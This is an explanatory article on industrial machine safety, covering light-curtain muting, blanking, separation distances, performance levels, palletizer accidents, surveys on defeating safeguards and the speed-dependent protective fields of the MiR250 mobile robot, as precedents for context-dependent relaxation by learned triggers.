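# Muting, Protective-Field Switching and Reduced-Speed Modes as Precedents for Context-Dependent Robot Safety

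## What does it mean to relax a safety function by context?

A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The most common one is a stop, in which a sensor detects a person and the machine comes to rest before the person reaches the moving parts. Machine builders suspend, narrow or loosen some safety functions under set conditions, usually because the machine could not do its work otherwise.

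On a packaging line, a light curtain guards the opening through which a conveyor carries loaded pallets. A pallet breaks the beams just as a person would, so the control system ignores the curtain while the pallet passes. In a warehouse, a mobile robot scans the floor ahead with a laser and stops if a person enters a set area. That area gets longer as the robot speeds up and shrinks when it slows to dock, so people may then stand closer. In a welding cell, a programmer walks through the gate to teach a robot arm new positions. The open gate would stop the arm during automatic operation, but in teaching mode the arm may move with someone beside it as long as it moves slowly.

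Muting, protective-field switching and reduced-speed modes are all relaxations, meaning changes that suspend, shrink or loosen a protective function. The signal that starts a relaxation and keeps it in force is its trigger. Here the triggers are a few photoelectric sensors, a speed measurement and a mode switch, none of which involves understanding the scene. A learned trigger, using a camera and a model trained on data, could identify the object in the opening as a pallet and detect whether anyone is walking next to it. The question is whether such a trigger may give the same kind of permission. The danger is a false permission, where the trigger allows the relaxation while a person is exposed to the hazard. Ordinary pallet sensors can also give false permissions, so engineers impose conditions on their use, and a learned trigger would have to meet those conditions or equivalent ones.

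### From sensor to safe state

A safety function is a chain in which a sensor registers an event, logic evaluates it, and an actuator or power switch brings the machine to a safe state, usually standstill. ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023), the main standard for safety-related machine controls, defines the chain as starting where the safety-related input arises, such as at the cam and roller of a position switch, and ending at the output of the elements that control power, such as the main contacts of a contactor. Even a good sensor gives no protection if the contactor it relies on sticks closed.

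The designer must specify a safety function before building it. According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a commentary from the German Social Accident Insurance, the specification must include the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time, the conditions for a restart and the operating modes in which the function must be active. Context is therefore part of the function's definition. The commentary adds that the choice of operating mode is itself a safety function when it enables or disables others, so the welding cell's teaching-mode switch needs its own specification and reliability grade.

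Light curtains and safety laser scanners are the two sensors that matter most here. A light curtain sends a row of parallel beams from one post to another and reacts when something interrupts them. A scanner sweeps a laser beam across a plane and detects the light that objects reflect. The installer draws a protective field within that plane, the area in which the scanner must detect a person and cause a stop. Both sensors are electro-sensitive protective equipment (ESPE). Their general standard is IEC 61496-1, and the current edition, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2020), describes such a device as a sensing part, a part that processes and monitors, and output switches. When the outputs are in the OFF-state, the machine stops and cannot start. A detected fault in the device also switches the outputs to OFF. After a stop, a restart interlock keeps the machine from restarting by itself.

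The design therefore favours stopping. IEC reserves the term "failure to danger" for a failure that prevents the outputs from going to OFF when they should, or delays them. Muting a light curtain deliberately creates much the same condition, because the machine keeps running when something breaks the beams.

### Grading the reliability

ISO 13849-1 grades the reliability of a safety function in five performance levels (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest). The grades are based on the PFH, the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The 2023 edition calls this an average frequency instead, which DGUV notes is not a technical change. A related family of standards uses safety integrity levels (SIL), and machinery needs only levels 1 to 3. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, considers both approaches valid for assessing machines.

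ESPE is also rated by device Type, in addition to PL and SIL. Type 1 is not used in practice. DGUV's *Relationship between the type of an ESPE and the SIL/PL* (2015) relates Types 2, 3 and 4 to PL and SIL, and Schneider Electric's *Performance Level (PL)* gives the numerical bands.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | ESPE Type for this level |
|---|---|---|
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | Type 4 (SIL 3) |
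| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | Type 3 (SIL 2) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Type 2 (SIL 1) |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | none of its own |
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | none of its own |

A PFH of 10⁻⁶ corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running, so PL d spans roughly 114 to 1,140 years per failure. A plant with a thousand such functions, all at the weak end of PL d and running around the clock, would average close to nine dangerous failures a year. Each failure means that a protection has been lost, and someone could get hurt if they rely on it before anyone notices.

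A risk assessment determines the level each function needs, based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way. ISO concedes that any method of estimating risk will produce some variance, because the criteria are partly subjective.

Types are still needed alongside PL and SIL because PFH covers only faults. If a scanner works exactly as designed but misses a person, say because dark clothing returns too little light, the miss does not count toward its PFH. A Type also covers optical performance, the detection principle and resistance to environmental influences. According to DGUV, a manufacturer may claim a PFH better than 10⁻⁶ for a Type 2 device, but the device remains Type 2. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the second edition of IEC 62046, which deals with applying presence-sensing devices to machines, also cautions that a SIL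 or PL alone does not show that a device is suitable as a safeguard. This matters for learned triggers because their typical mistakes involve no broken part.

For a long time light curtains came only in Types 2 and 4, so a designer who needed PL d had to buy Type 4. Pilz's *EN/IEC 61496*, a manufacturer's guide, dates the addition of Type 3 to 2020.

### How far away the safeguard must stand

A light curtain only helps if the machine stops before the person arrives. The required gap is the separation distance S, and its long-standing formula is

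S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection to standstill, and C is an allowance for how far a hand or arm can get through the beams before the device reacts. The current edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), also known as ISO 13855, renames that allowance the reaching distance, D_DS. An explanation by the company Pilz, in Motion and Mechatronics' *Safety Standard EN ISO 13855 for the Positioning of Safeguards* (2025), gives the new formula as

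S = K × T + D_DS + Z

with Z as a supplement for matters such as measurement uncertainty or fading brakes. K is 2,000 mm/s for arms and hands and 1,600 mm/s for walking. If the higher speed gives a result above 500 mm, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but S must then be at least 500 mm. It may never fall below 100 mm.

Take a machine behind a vertical light curtain. The curtain and its controller respond in 40 ms, the machine needs 250 ms to stop, and the designer adds 10 ms of tolerance, so T is 0.30 s. Assume 130 mm for D_DS and 20 mm for Z; the real values depend on the device and its mounting. With K at 2,000 mm/s:

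S = 2,000 × 0.30 + 130 + 20 = 750 mm

That is above 500 mm, so the designer may use walking speed:

S = 1,600 × 0.30 + 130 + 20 = 630 mm

The curtain must stand at least 630 mm from the nearest dangerous point. Now let the same machine run slowly enough to stop in 100 ms. T drops to 0.15 s, and S at 2,000 mm/s comes to 450 mm. Lower speed has bought a closer approach without any loss of protection, which is the reasoning behind the mobile robot's shrinking field. (For a machine that drives towards the person, the formula gains a further term for the distance that the machine itself covers.)

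The calculation depends on assumptions about people as well as machines. ISO excludes running, jumping and falling, and covers only people aged 14 and older. Within those limits, the designer can measure or look up every quantity, and anyone can roughly check the result with a stopwatch and a tape measure.

### Muting, blanking, override and defeat

A light curtain cannot distinguish a pallet from a leg, so it stops the machine for either. Industry has several ways to work around this limitation, and people who work with machines sometimes confuse the terms for them.

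Muting is the temporary, automatic suspension of a safety function by the safety-related part of the control system. SICK's *Safe material flow* (2023), an article from a maker of safety sensors, explains what this definition requires. The suspension must end, and every safety function must then return. The control system must decide on the suspension without a human, using signals that reliably distinguish the material from a person. Something else must keep people safe in the meantime. With a full pallet, the load itself does this by blocking the opening so that nobody can walk through. Every properly designed case of muting has such a compensating measure, meaning another protection that covers the risk during the relaxation. Much of the remaining protection comes from how the sensors are arranged.

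Blanking makes a light curtain ignore an object in a chosen part of its detection zone. In fixed blanking that part stays in place, while in floating blanking it follows a moving object, such as a metal sheet that an operator feeds into a press. Dietrich (2026), in *Customizing Light Curtain Configuration*, describes the usual procedure: a technician blocks the beams to be ignored, starts a teach mode by switch or key, and returns the curtain to service once it has stored the pattern. If the lowest few beams are blanked, an empty pallet can enter without tripping the curtain, but a person standing on it still interrupts the beams above.

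Muting and blanking are better distinguished by time than by extent. Dietrich uses extent, with muting for the whole curtain and blanking for a section, but SICK also describes partial muting, which suspends only some of the beams. Muting needs a trigger each time and ends when the trigger goes away, while blanking is a setting that remains in force until somebody changes it. A learned trigger would therefore be an alternative to muting sensors and to the signals that switch a scanner between protective fields, but it has little to do with blanking.

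In an override, a person decides to relax the safety function. Suppose a pallet jams halfway through the light curtain and the muting sequence breaks off. The machine stops and cannot restart until the beams are clear, but the pallet is blocking them. An operator who can see the opening holds down a control, and the conveyor moves the pallet out. This control fits what ISO calls a safety-related manual control device, which requires deliberate human action and can immediately increase the risk. Under the standard, designers position these controls so that a person inside the guarded space cannot reach them past the safeguard.

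Defeat is the improper bypassing of a safeguard, such as by taping over a sensor, keeping a spare key in a gate switch, or placing cardboard in front of the muting sensors so that the light curtain stays muted. The standards make designers partly responsible for preventing it. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 obliges them to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function and to consider early on whether people can work with it. A curtain that halted the line for every pallet would soon be defeated on most factory floors. This is an argument for relaxation by context, and it would count in favour of a learned trigger that caused fewer unnecessary stops, but it does not excuse false permissions.

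### What "certified" covers

Concluding that a machine is safe takes at least three separate judgements beyond certifying a device used in it. Suppliers like to say that the device is certified, though, and buyers tend to take this to mean that the machine is safe.

The certificate covers the component. An independent body examines a sample of the light curtain against IEC 61496, including how it behaves under heat, humidity, electrical interference, shock and outside light. The IEC writes standards but does not certify anything itself. Pilz explains that manufacturers in Europe need this examination because the standard does not carry a presumption of conformity, the legal rule that a product following a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the law. According to DGUV, the general part of the standard was harmonised in 2015, but the parts on light curtains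 and scanners were not.

The manufacturer is responsible for the conformity of the whole machine. According to Siemens's guidance, the manufacturer uses the CE mark to confirm that the machine complies with all relevant directives. The mark does not by itself show that an outsider has checked anything. ISO likewise does not specify whether a third party, the company's own staff or an independent test house should assess the control system.

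The installation needs its own risk assessment, carried out on site with the actual conveyor, stopping time and gap beside the pallet. IEC does not recommend how to apply a protective device to any particular machine and leaves that to the supplier, the user and the enforcing authority. If a certified Type 4 curtain is mounted 300 mm from the machine in the example above, which needs 630 mm, a walking person will reach the blades before they stop.

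Machine safety standards come in three types. Type-A standards, such as ISO 12100, set out basic concepts and risk assessment for all machines. Type-B standards, such as ISO 13849-1 and ISO 13855, cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. Type-C standards cover a particular machine or group of machines. When a machine is built to a type-C standard, that standard's requirements take precedence wherever they differ from the general ones. If it specifies a separation distance, the designer uses that distance instead of calculating one with the formula in ISO 13855.

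The specific standard is often the older one. SICK gives the example of pallet wrappers, whose type-C standard dates from 2013 and doesn't cover later devices. A designer who wants to use a newer device can go back to the general risk assessment and argue that it protects at least as well. This is harder to argue for a sensor with no product standard of its own, because IEC regards the suitability of such a device as the sole protection as unknown and calls for adequate research before anyone selects it. The IEC 61496 series has parts for light curtains, laser scanners, radar, and camera systems that use reference patterns or stereo vision, but none for a camera whose output comes from a trained model.

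## How does a light curtain let a pallet through but stop a person?

A light curtain can let a pallet through without recognising it. In a muting system, a few ordinary sensors along the conveyor detect the approaching object, and the control system ignores the curtain only while their signals match the pattern expected of a load. A danger notice in Siemens' *Sequential Muting of a Light Curtain with S7-1500* (2021), an application guide for programmers, states the basic requirement that a person must not be able to produce the same signal sequence as a transported object. Sensors alone cannot fully guarantee this, so the standards also limit when muting may start and how long it may last, and they require a way to keep people out while the curtain is muted.

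### One pallet, second by second

In one example, a conveyor carries a loaded pallet 1.2 m long through the curtain at 0.2 m/s. Two photoelectric sensors, M1 and M2, stand 0.5 m and 0.25 m in front of the curtain. Two more, M3 and M4, stand 0.25 m and 0.5 m behind it, on the hazard side. Each sensor sends a beam across the conveyor and switches when the load blocks it. Time zero is when the front edge of the load reaches M1.

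| Time | Position of the load | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | front reaches M1 | timers start |
| 1.25 s | front reaches M2 | muting starts |
| 2.5 s | front reaches the curtain | beams broken, machine keeps running |
| 3.75 s | front reaches M3 | muting continues |
| 5.0 s | front reaches M4 | load blocks all four sensors |
| 6.0 s | rear clears M1 | M3 and M4 now keep muting in force |
| 7.25 s | rear clears M2 | muting continues |
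| 8.5 s | rear clears the curtain | beams free again |
| 9.75 s | rear clears M3 | muting ends |
| 11.0 s | rear clears M4 | system ready for the next pallet |

Muting lasts 8.5 s, and the load blocks the beams for 6 s of it. Protection is weakest during the other 2.5 s, half before the load enters the beams and half after it leaves, because the opening is empty and the machine would ignore a broken beam. The sensors are positioned to keep these periods short, so muting starts when the load is 250 mm from the curtain and ends when it is 250 mm past it.

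The arrangement suits only a narrow range of loads. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual* describes a ready-made block of safety software for four sensors, which requires the load to reach both M3 and M4 before it leaves M1 or M2. The load must therefore be longer than the 1.0 m between M1 and M4. A pallet 0.8 m long would clear M1 after 4 s, one second before reaching M4, and the software would treat this as an error and stop the machine. Pallets must also be more than 1.0 m apart, because the block reports an error if a new load reaches M1 while the previous one is still at M4.

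### The conditions and what they are for

Two standards set the conditions for muting. Annex A of IEC 61496-1 covers the device's muting function. ABB's manual quotes the annex from the 2012 edition, and ABB's *Configuration and programming* gives the same core clauses from the 2004 edition, so those clauses had been stable for years before the current edition of 2020. IEC 62046 covers the device's use on a machine, and IEC lists updated muting requirements among the technical changes in the second edition, of July 2026. The IEC 62046 requirements described below, including the 200 mm limit on side gaps, come from the 2018 edition, so anyone designing a system now has to check them against the new text.

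At least two independent signals must start muting, and Annex A calls for both sources to be hard-wired. A reflective sensor shows why one signal is not enough. It sends light to a reflector and reports a load when the light stops coming back. If a forklift knocks the reflector out of line, or dust covers it, the sensor gives the same signal as it would for a pallet. Loss of light in the light curtain stops the machine, but in this muting sensor it provides one of the signals needed to keep the machine running. An older text of IEC 62046, reproduced in *Configuration and programming*, states that a single fault must not be able to cause muting. The individual sensors can then be ordinary devices. ABB lists proximity switches, photoelectric barriers and limit switches, and notes that they do not have to be fail-safe.

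The signals must also arrive in the correct sequence, within the correct time, or both, and conflicting signals must not produce muting. ABB's software allows at most 4 s between the two sensors of a pair, the same limit that the older text of IEC 62046 recommends. With sensors 0.25 m apart, a conveyor slower than about 0.06 m/s would exceed this limit. Checking the sequence helps detect faults as well as people. The software reacts to a change in a signal and not only to its presence, so if M1 has signalled a load since the previous evening and M2 then switches, the software shows an error message and triggers a stop.

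Muting must not start when the curtain has already tripped. Suppose someone steps into the beams, the machine stops, and then a pallet reaches M1 and M2. If muting could begin then, it would cancel the stop signal while the person was still in the beams.

Muting must stop as soon as the first of the signals that sustain it changes state. As at the start of muting, Annex A requires at least two independent sources, and it does not allow the end of muting to depend only on the curtain becoming clear. If it did, a person walking close behind a pallet could enter while the system was still muted, because the person would block the beams before the load had cleared them. In the example, muting ends at 9.75 s whatever is in the beams, and if that is a person, the machine stops. A stuck M4 would not prolong muting, because M3 has already ended it.

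The time limit deals with a load that stops moving. A pallet that jams in the opening can block the sensors in a valid pattern for hours. Annex A therefore requires a wrong sequence or an expired time limit to lead to a lock-out or a restart interlock if the signals do not remain present, so that the machine does not simply carry on. ABB's software allows a maximum muting time of up to 120 minutes, but this is the range of the setting, not a recommendation. In the example, muting should end 9.75 s after the load reaches M1, and a limit of about 12 s would leave some margin for a slow conveyor. The 2026 edition of IEC 62046 also illustrates a time limit controlled by a conveyor signal, which could let a line pause normally without causing a fault.

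Protection against misuse is the least exact of the conditions. According to SICK, the 2018 edition requires measures against people circumventing the safeguard and against foreseeable misuse, including manipulation. It also requires protection against muting that starts by accident, or never ends, because someone has damaged a sensor or pushed it out of line. One widely used measure is an enable signal, which the machine's controller sends only when the cycle is due to receive or release a pallet. Without this signal, the muting sensors have no effect. If somebody blocks both sensors at any other time, ABB's software reports an error, switches off its outputs and waits for an operator to acknowledge the fault. The enable signal limits when someone can misuse the sensors, but a person who knows the cycle can still wait for the right moment.

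Designers may depart from the illustrated arrangements. IEC describes the examples in its annexes as representative and not meant to restrict new technology, and SICK reads the 2018 edition as permitting any solution that is at least as safe. Every arrangement must still prevent people from getting through the opening towards the hazard while the curtain is muted.

### Why the sensors stand so far apart

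A time limit alone does not prevent a person from being mistaken for a pallet. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed in the separation-distance formula, a person gets from M1 to M2 in about 0.16 s, well within the 4 s limit. The pallet takes 1.25 s, but ABB's software sets no minimum for that interval, so it cannot reject a person for moving faster than the pallet.

The system distinguishes a load from a person by length, since a load must still be blocking M1 when it reaches M2. With the beams 250 mm apart, a leg that is, for example, 150 mm thick at beam height would leave M1 while its front was still 100 mm short of M2. It would briefly block neither beam, and the software would report an error. If the beams were only 100 mm apart, the same leg would block both at once, and muting would start as though a load had arrived.

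The 0.25 m spacing keeps one leg from blocking both M1 and M2, but someone in mid-stride can easily have one foot at each, and a torso may be deep enough to cover both beams if the sensors are mounted higher up. Muting would then begin, but it would end with an error when the rear foot left M1, unless M3 and M4 were already blocked. To walk all the way through, the person would have to keep M1 and M2 blocked until M3 and M4 were blocked too, and two legs cannot block four beams spread over a metre of conveyor. Someone straddling the first pair could still briefly reach an arm through the curtain, 250 mm ahead, so the enable signal and the position of the conveyor have to cover that case.

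The muting annex of IEC 62046 gives minimum distances between the first two beams. The installer has to check the 0.25 m spacing against them, because the calculation above shows only that this spacing distinguishes a single leg from a load. Whether a pallet starts muting also depends on the mounting height of the beams, which the annex covers in another drawing. If the beams run above the pallet's deck, an empty pallet passes underneath and does not start muting, whereas beams at deck height detect the pallet whether it is loaded or empty.

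Length doesn't distinguish a load from a person lying or sitting on the conveyor. A person stretched out is longer than 1.0 m and would block the four sensors in the right order, much as a load does, so designers can't rely on the sensors alone.

### Crossed beams and exit-only muting

The annex to IEC 62046 calls the layout with four parallel beams the T configuration. In the X configuration, two beams run diagonally across the conveyor and cross just behind the light curtain. Muting starts when a load blocks both beams within the permitted time and ends when it clears either one. Siemens notes that this layout needs two fewer sensors but makes the positioning harder, and that the load must have a minimum length and width.

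Here width separates a load from a person. Anything that blocks both diagonals at once has to be at least as wide as the distance between them, and that distance shrinks to nothing at the crossing point. For two symmetrical diagonals, the distance between the beams is

d = 2 × W × y / L

where W is the width of the opening from sensor to reflector, L is the length of conveyor that the diagonals cover, and y is the distance from the crossing point, measured along the conveyor. Suppose W is 1.2 m and L is 0.4 m, so that d is six times y. A person 450 mm across the shoulders could block both beams from 75 mm before the crossing point. If the crossing point lies 80 mm behind the curtain, that person breaks the live curtain first and the machine stops. A centred load 800 mm wide blocks both diagonals 133 mm before the crossing point, which is 53 mm in front of the curtain, so muting starts just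 in time.

Setting the crossing point 80 mm behind the curtain also widens the gap behind the load. The load clears the diagonals only when its back edge is 133 mm past the crossing point, or 213 mm past the curtain, and until then somebody could slip in behind it. Siemens therefore wants the crossing point behind the curtain, so that people do not trigger muting, but as close to it as possible, so that nobody can follow the load unnoticed. If the diagonals were stretched over 1 m of conveyor, the crossing point would have to lie about 190 mm behind the curtain to keep the same person out, and the gap behind the load would grow to more than half a metre.

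These figures are for a person who walks in with arms at their sides. Outstretched arms span much more than 450 mm, and two people can block two beams wherever the beams are placed. The X configuration therefore depends more on the enable signal than the T configuration does. It also gives less information. According to ABB, its two-sensor software cannot detect which way the load is moving, although it can report sensor signals that never change. IEC's drawings include a warning that crossed muting beams are unsuitable if they do not cross the light curtain.

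The L configuration is for goods that only leave the hazard zone. Both muting sensors stand inside the zone, where a person outside cannot reach them without first breaking the curtain. The load clears the sensors before it clears the curtain, so muting has to continue briefly after the sensor signals end. IEC shows two versions. In the one with timing control, the curtain itself ends the muting, and in the one with sequence control, a timer does. If the timer is set too long, the opening stays unguarded after the load has gone, so the setting has to match the speed of the conveyor.

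### The load as the barrier

While the curtain is muted, the load replaces it as the safeguard, which works only if the load fills the opening. If the pallet were half as wide as the conveyor and someone could walk in beside it, even perfect muting sensors would wrongly mute the curtain every time.

Leuze's *Improving Machine Safety* (2026), an article by a manufacturer of safety sensors, gives a limit of 200 mm for the gap on either side of the load, based on the edition then in force. The opening for a load 800 mm wide can therefore be at most 1,200 mm wide, and the load must be exactly centred. If it arrives 50 mm off centre, the gap on one side is 250 mm. Guide rails that centre the pallet are therefore part of the protection, although they are not usually called safety devices. Leuze adds that gaps on real lines are often much larger than the limit.

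Making the gap as small as possible is no solution either, since a moving load can crush a person or an arm against a fixed post. SICK notes that the 2018 edition gives guidance on both maximum and minimum distances between the material and the enclosure. Where no single gap suits both requirements, designers add something to fill it:

- Swing doors close the space on each side of the load. SICK's muting module accepts additional safety sensors for such doors, so opening a door can stop the machine.
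- IEC also shows a further light curtain on each side, which guards the gap while the main curtain is muted.
- Partial muting leaves the beams above the load active, so a person standing on the pallet still interrupts them.

Partial muting costs little and deals with the case that sensor spacing cannot solve. It helps less with someone crouching behind a tall load.

An upright laser scanner can match the opening more closely to the load, because its protective field need not be a full rectangle. SICK describes reshaping the field so that it stays active everywhere around the load's outline. Leuze offers a version with two scanners, in which distance sensors measure the position and width of the goods and the system opens only the matching part of the field. Leuze rates this arrangement at PL d. Because the opening adapts to the load, the designer does not have to make every load fit one opening.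 Some certified light curtains check the pattern of interrupted beams instead of using muting.

### The dispute over muting lamps

A muting system doesn't always need a lamp to show when muting is active. Many engineers believe it does, which SICK calls a misconception. ISO 13849-1 states only that some applications need an indication, though some type-C standards do prescribe a lamp for their machines. A lamp that warns workers the curtain is off could also show an impatient worker when to enter. Under the 2018 edition of IEC 62046, designers who fit an indicator are to consider whether it might encourage people to try to get in.

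Other sources are stricter. Annex A of the 2012 edition of IEC 61496-1, as ABB quotes it, calls for a mute status signal or an indicator, and ABB's own instructions require indicator lights. PLCnext's documentation for one of its two-sensor muting blocks, which are software for safety controllers, says the block reports muting as active only if the lamp works, so a blown bulb would stop production.

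The conflict is partly about wording, since a status signal can go to a control panel without a lamp at the opening. A designer should first check the type-C standard for the machine. If the standard leaves the choice open, the case for a lamp at the opening is weak where strangers and hurried staff pass by, but stronger where trained technicians need to see why a curtain is not reacting.

### How muting goes wrong in practice

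Muting designs fail most obviously when the trigger does not depend on the load. Leuze describes mesh containers, whose openings keep the muting sensors from giving a steady signal. Some plants get around this by letting the pallet underneath trigger muting. According to Leuze, the standard does not permit this because a person could disable the curtain with an empty pallet, which leaves the opening free for anyone to walk through. Leuze plausibly explains that some plants do not know the requirements well, while others knowingly accept a risky compromise to keep the line running.

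Half-loaded pallets cause a less visible problem. They trigger muting in the correct sequence and within the time limits, but the load no longer fills the opening. The muting sensors don't detect the gap because they measure length along the conveyor, not the space at the sides. The person who decided to ship half pallets may not know that the safety function relied on the width of the goods.

Forklifts are harder still. In the arrangement Leuze describes, induction loops in the floor or ultrasonic sensors detect the truck and mute the curtain so that it can drive in. A person might then walk through the same opening, wrongly assuming that breaking the beams has stopped the machine. Leuze reports that a new draft of EN 415-4, a German and European standard for packaging machines, no longer allows this use of muting. In the replacement, the curtain stops the machine every time, and the machine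 restarts automatically once a set sequence of loop signals confirms that the truck has left. Leuze sells such alternatives, which is a reason to check its account of the limits of muting against the standard itself, but its objection to forklift muting doesn't depend on its products.

Another alternative, which both SICK and Leuze offer, replaces the external muting sensors with a signal from the conveyor's controller followed by an interruption of the curtain itself. In Leuze's version, the load must enter the curtain within 4 s of the signal. The designer must also time the signal so that the load is less than 200 mm from the curtain when the signal arrives, which leaves too little room for anyone to get in ahead of the load. The 250 mm in the pallet example would exceed that limit.

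*Worker Killed when Caught Inside a Palletizer Hoist Area* (2007), published by NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety research, documents what can happen when a light curtain stays off longer than necessary. It describes an official investigation in Massachusetts into a death at a machine that stacked ice cream containers on pallets. Fixed cages guarded three sides of the machine's hoist, and a light curtain guarded the fourth, where full pallets came out. When a pallet was complete, the control system switched the curtain off to let the pallet out, and kept it off until the machine had detected the next empty pallet in the correct position.

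The machine sometimes failed to detect broken or crooked pallets. The hoist then stood still and the curtain stayed off, so operators routinely walked in through the exit to straighten the pallet. In March 2004, a 45-year-old operator with about eight years at the company apparently did so at 1:30 a.m. during an overtime shift. Nobody saw the accident itself. Once he had moved the pallet, the machine detected it and raised the hoist with him on top, crushing him against the upper part of the machine before a colleague could reach an emergency stop.

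NIOSH does not call this muting, but the system lacked safeguards that muting requires. The curtain stayed off after the full pallet had left, when no load was blocking the opening. There was no time limit, so a jammed pallet could keep the curtain off indefinitely. The same signal switched the curtain back on and started the hoist, and by then the operator was past the curtain, where it could not detect him. If the curtain had come back on as soon as the full pallet left, it would have stopped him at the exit or kept the hoist from rising.

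The investigators recommended other measures, including better pallets, a procedure for locking the machine's power off before anyone goes in, and sensors that stop the hoist when it meets an obstruction. The employer said it would install a second curtain so that one of the two would always be active. These measures are compatible, but the second curtain, unlike the lockout procedure, doesn't depend on a tired worker interrupting the job at half past one in the morning.

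Two older American reports describe similar accidents, although neither involves a muted curtain. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, reports in *Employee killed when caught in palletizer* that a forklift operator reached in through a home-made gate in 1990 to pull an empty pallet into place, tripped the electric eye that signalled the lift to rise, and died. OSHA's *Employee injured when palletizer actuates unexpectedly* describes a worker who in 1987 moved a misaligned bag that had apparently been blocking a light beam, and the machine started. In all three cases, a person clearing a jam triggered the signal that set the machine moving. Designers of muting systems have to consider this person as well as someone who walks in by mistake. Three cases over two decades don't show how often muting fails, and only one of them involves a curtain that a control system had switched off.

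### How often people defeat safeguards

Better figures exist for how often people defeat protective devices, though they rest on estimates. According to DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers began a planned two-year project in 2003. Their association, the HVBG, published the results as *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006). The project team used a short questionnaire to collect safety experts' estimates of how common tampering was, and a longer one to record actual cases on machines in detail.

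Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, report 940 returned copies of the first questionnaire and 202 analysed cases from the second. The average estimate from inspectors and safety engineers was that people in metalworking companies had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated a further 23%. Nobody counted the devices. The sum, 37%, has since become a standard figure in German safety work. *Machine safety* (2012), an article in KANBrief, the newsletter of a German commission on safety and standards, repeats it as a finding about machinery in general. The article also prints two different values, 25% and 34%, under the same label for accidents caused by tampering, so neither is safe to quote.

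Asked when tampering was necessary, the experts named setting up the machine 372 times and the input or output of material 118 times. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without tampering. Operators rated the resulting danger much lower than inspectors did, and often faced no consequences for tampering. KANBrief adds that tampering was also widespread on new machines, and traces much of the problem to machines that lacked a safe way to set up, adjust or clear faults. The operator in Massachusetts was there to clear the same kind of fault, but he did not have to tamper with the curtain because the machine had already switched it off.

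A later survey gives a somewhat better picture of light curtains. For DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, 839 people, most of them safety professionals, answered 16 questions between 2020 and 2022. They estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. The survey also asked which kinds of safeguard people defeat frequently or permanently:

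| Kind of safeguard | Respondents who answered "frequently" or "permanently" |
|---|---|
| Movable guards, such as interlocked doors | 45.4% |
| Fixed guards, such as fences | 32.1% |
| Protective devices, such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats | 14.9% |

DGUV says the figure for protective devices is low because they get in the way less. This fits the case for muting, but the survey cannot show that muting is responsible, because it groups light barriers with two-hand controls and mats and has no questions about muting.

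The fall from 37% to 27.2% may not reflect progress, because the first figure is a share of protective devices in metalworking and the second is a share of machines across all industries. In the wood and metal industries alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines. Among the respondents, 57.3% believed that defeat had become less common over ten years. DGUV recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people with an interest in the subject were probably more likely to answer.

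Half of the respondents knew of a case in which a superior was aware of the defeat, and 25.7% said defeat had already caused an accident in a company where they worked or which they supervised. Where managers tolerated defeat at least sometimes, an estimated 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere.

When DGUV asked what would help most, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, such as control systems that detect when a safeguard has been defeated and cameras that can distinguish people from machinery. A clear commitment from management followed at 66.9%. Lüken and colleagues had already suggested "intelligent" camera systems in 2006 as a way to protect operators without disturbing them or slowing production. The respondents were rating an idea, since the survey did not ask whether they had ever worked with such a camera or how often it had missed someone.

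## How does a mobile robot choose its protective field?

A mobile robot normally chooses its protective field by its speed, because a faster robot needs more room to stop. Unlike muting, field switching leaves the sensors on and changes only the area they monitor. A safety controller selects from a small set of fields that the manufacturer has drawn and tested beforehand, rather than calculating a new one as the robot drives. The main trigger for switching is the measured rotation speed of the robot's wheels.

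The MiR250, from the Danish company Mobile Industrial Robots, is a useful case because several editions of its manual give the field sizes. It carries up to 250 kg through factories and warehouses, among people and without a fence.

### From the wheels to the brakes

According to Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 User Guide* (2020), encoders on the robot's two drive motors measure how fast the wheels turn. The safety PLC, a programmable controller built for safety functions, uses these readings to activate the field that matches the robot's speed and direction. Two laser scanners at opposite corners of the robot monitor that field. If they detect something inside it, the PLC opens contactors that cut power to the motors, and the brakes stop the robot. The mechanical brakes need power to release, so a loss of power leaves the robot braked.

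The robot restarts automatically once its active field has been clear for two seconds. A stationary robot uses one of its shortest fields, so a person standing a metre away doesn't keep it stopped. It could set off slowly and stop again once the person was inside the active field, unless its navigation software had found a way around them.

The table below compares the forward fields from July 2020 with those in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Shelf Carrier User Guide* (2023), which covers the same robot with a shelf-carrying module. The last two columns apply to driving without a shelf.

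| Speed (m/s) | Field, July 2020 (mm) | Field, December 2023 (mm) | Measured stopping distance (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.10, pivoting | 80 | 250 | not given |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 180 | 350 | 135 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 360 | 500 | 285 |
| 0.50 to 0.90 | 780 | 835 | 620 |
| 0.90 to 1.30 | 1,350 | 1,310 | 1,095 |
| 1.30 to 1.70 | 2,100 | 1,930 | 1,715 |
| 1.70 to 2.10 | 2,850 | 2,625 | 2,410 |

The 2020 guide lists the third speed band as 0.10 to 0.50 m/s, which overlaps the second band. The later guide starts the third band at 0.30 m/s and ends the top band at 2.07 m/s, slightly above the robot's rated speed of 2.0 m/s in Mobile Industrial Robots' *MiR250 Specifications* (2025).

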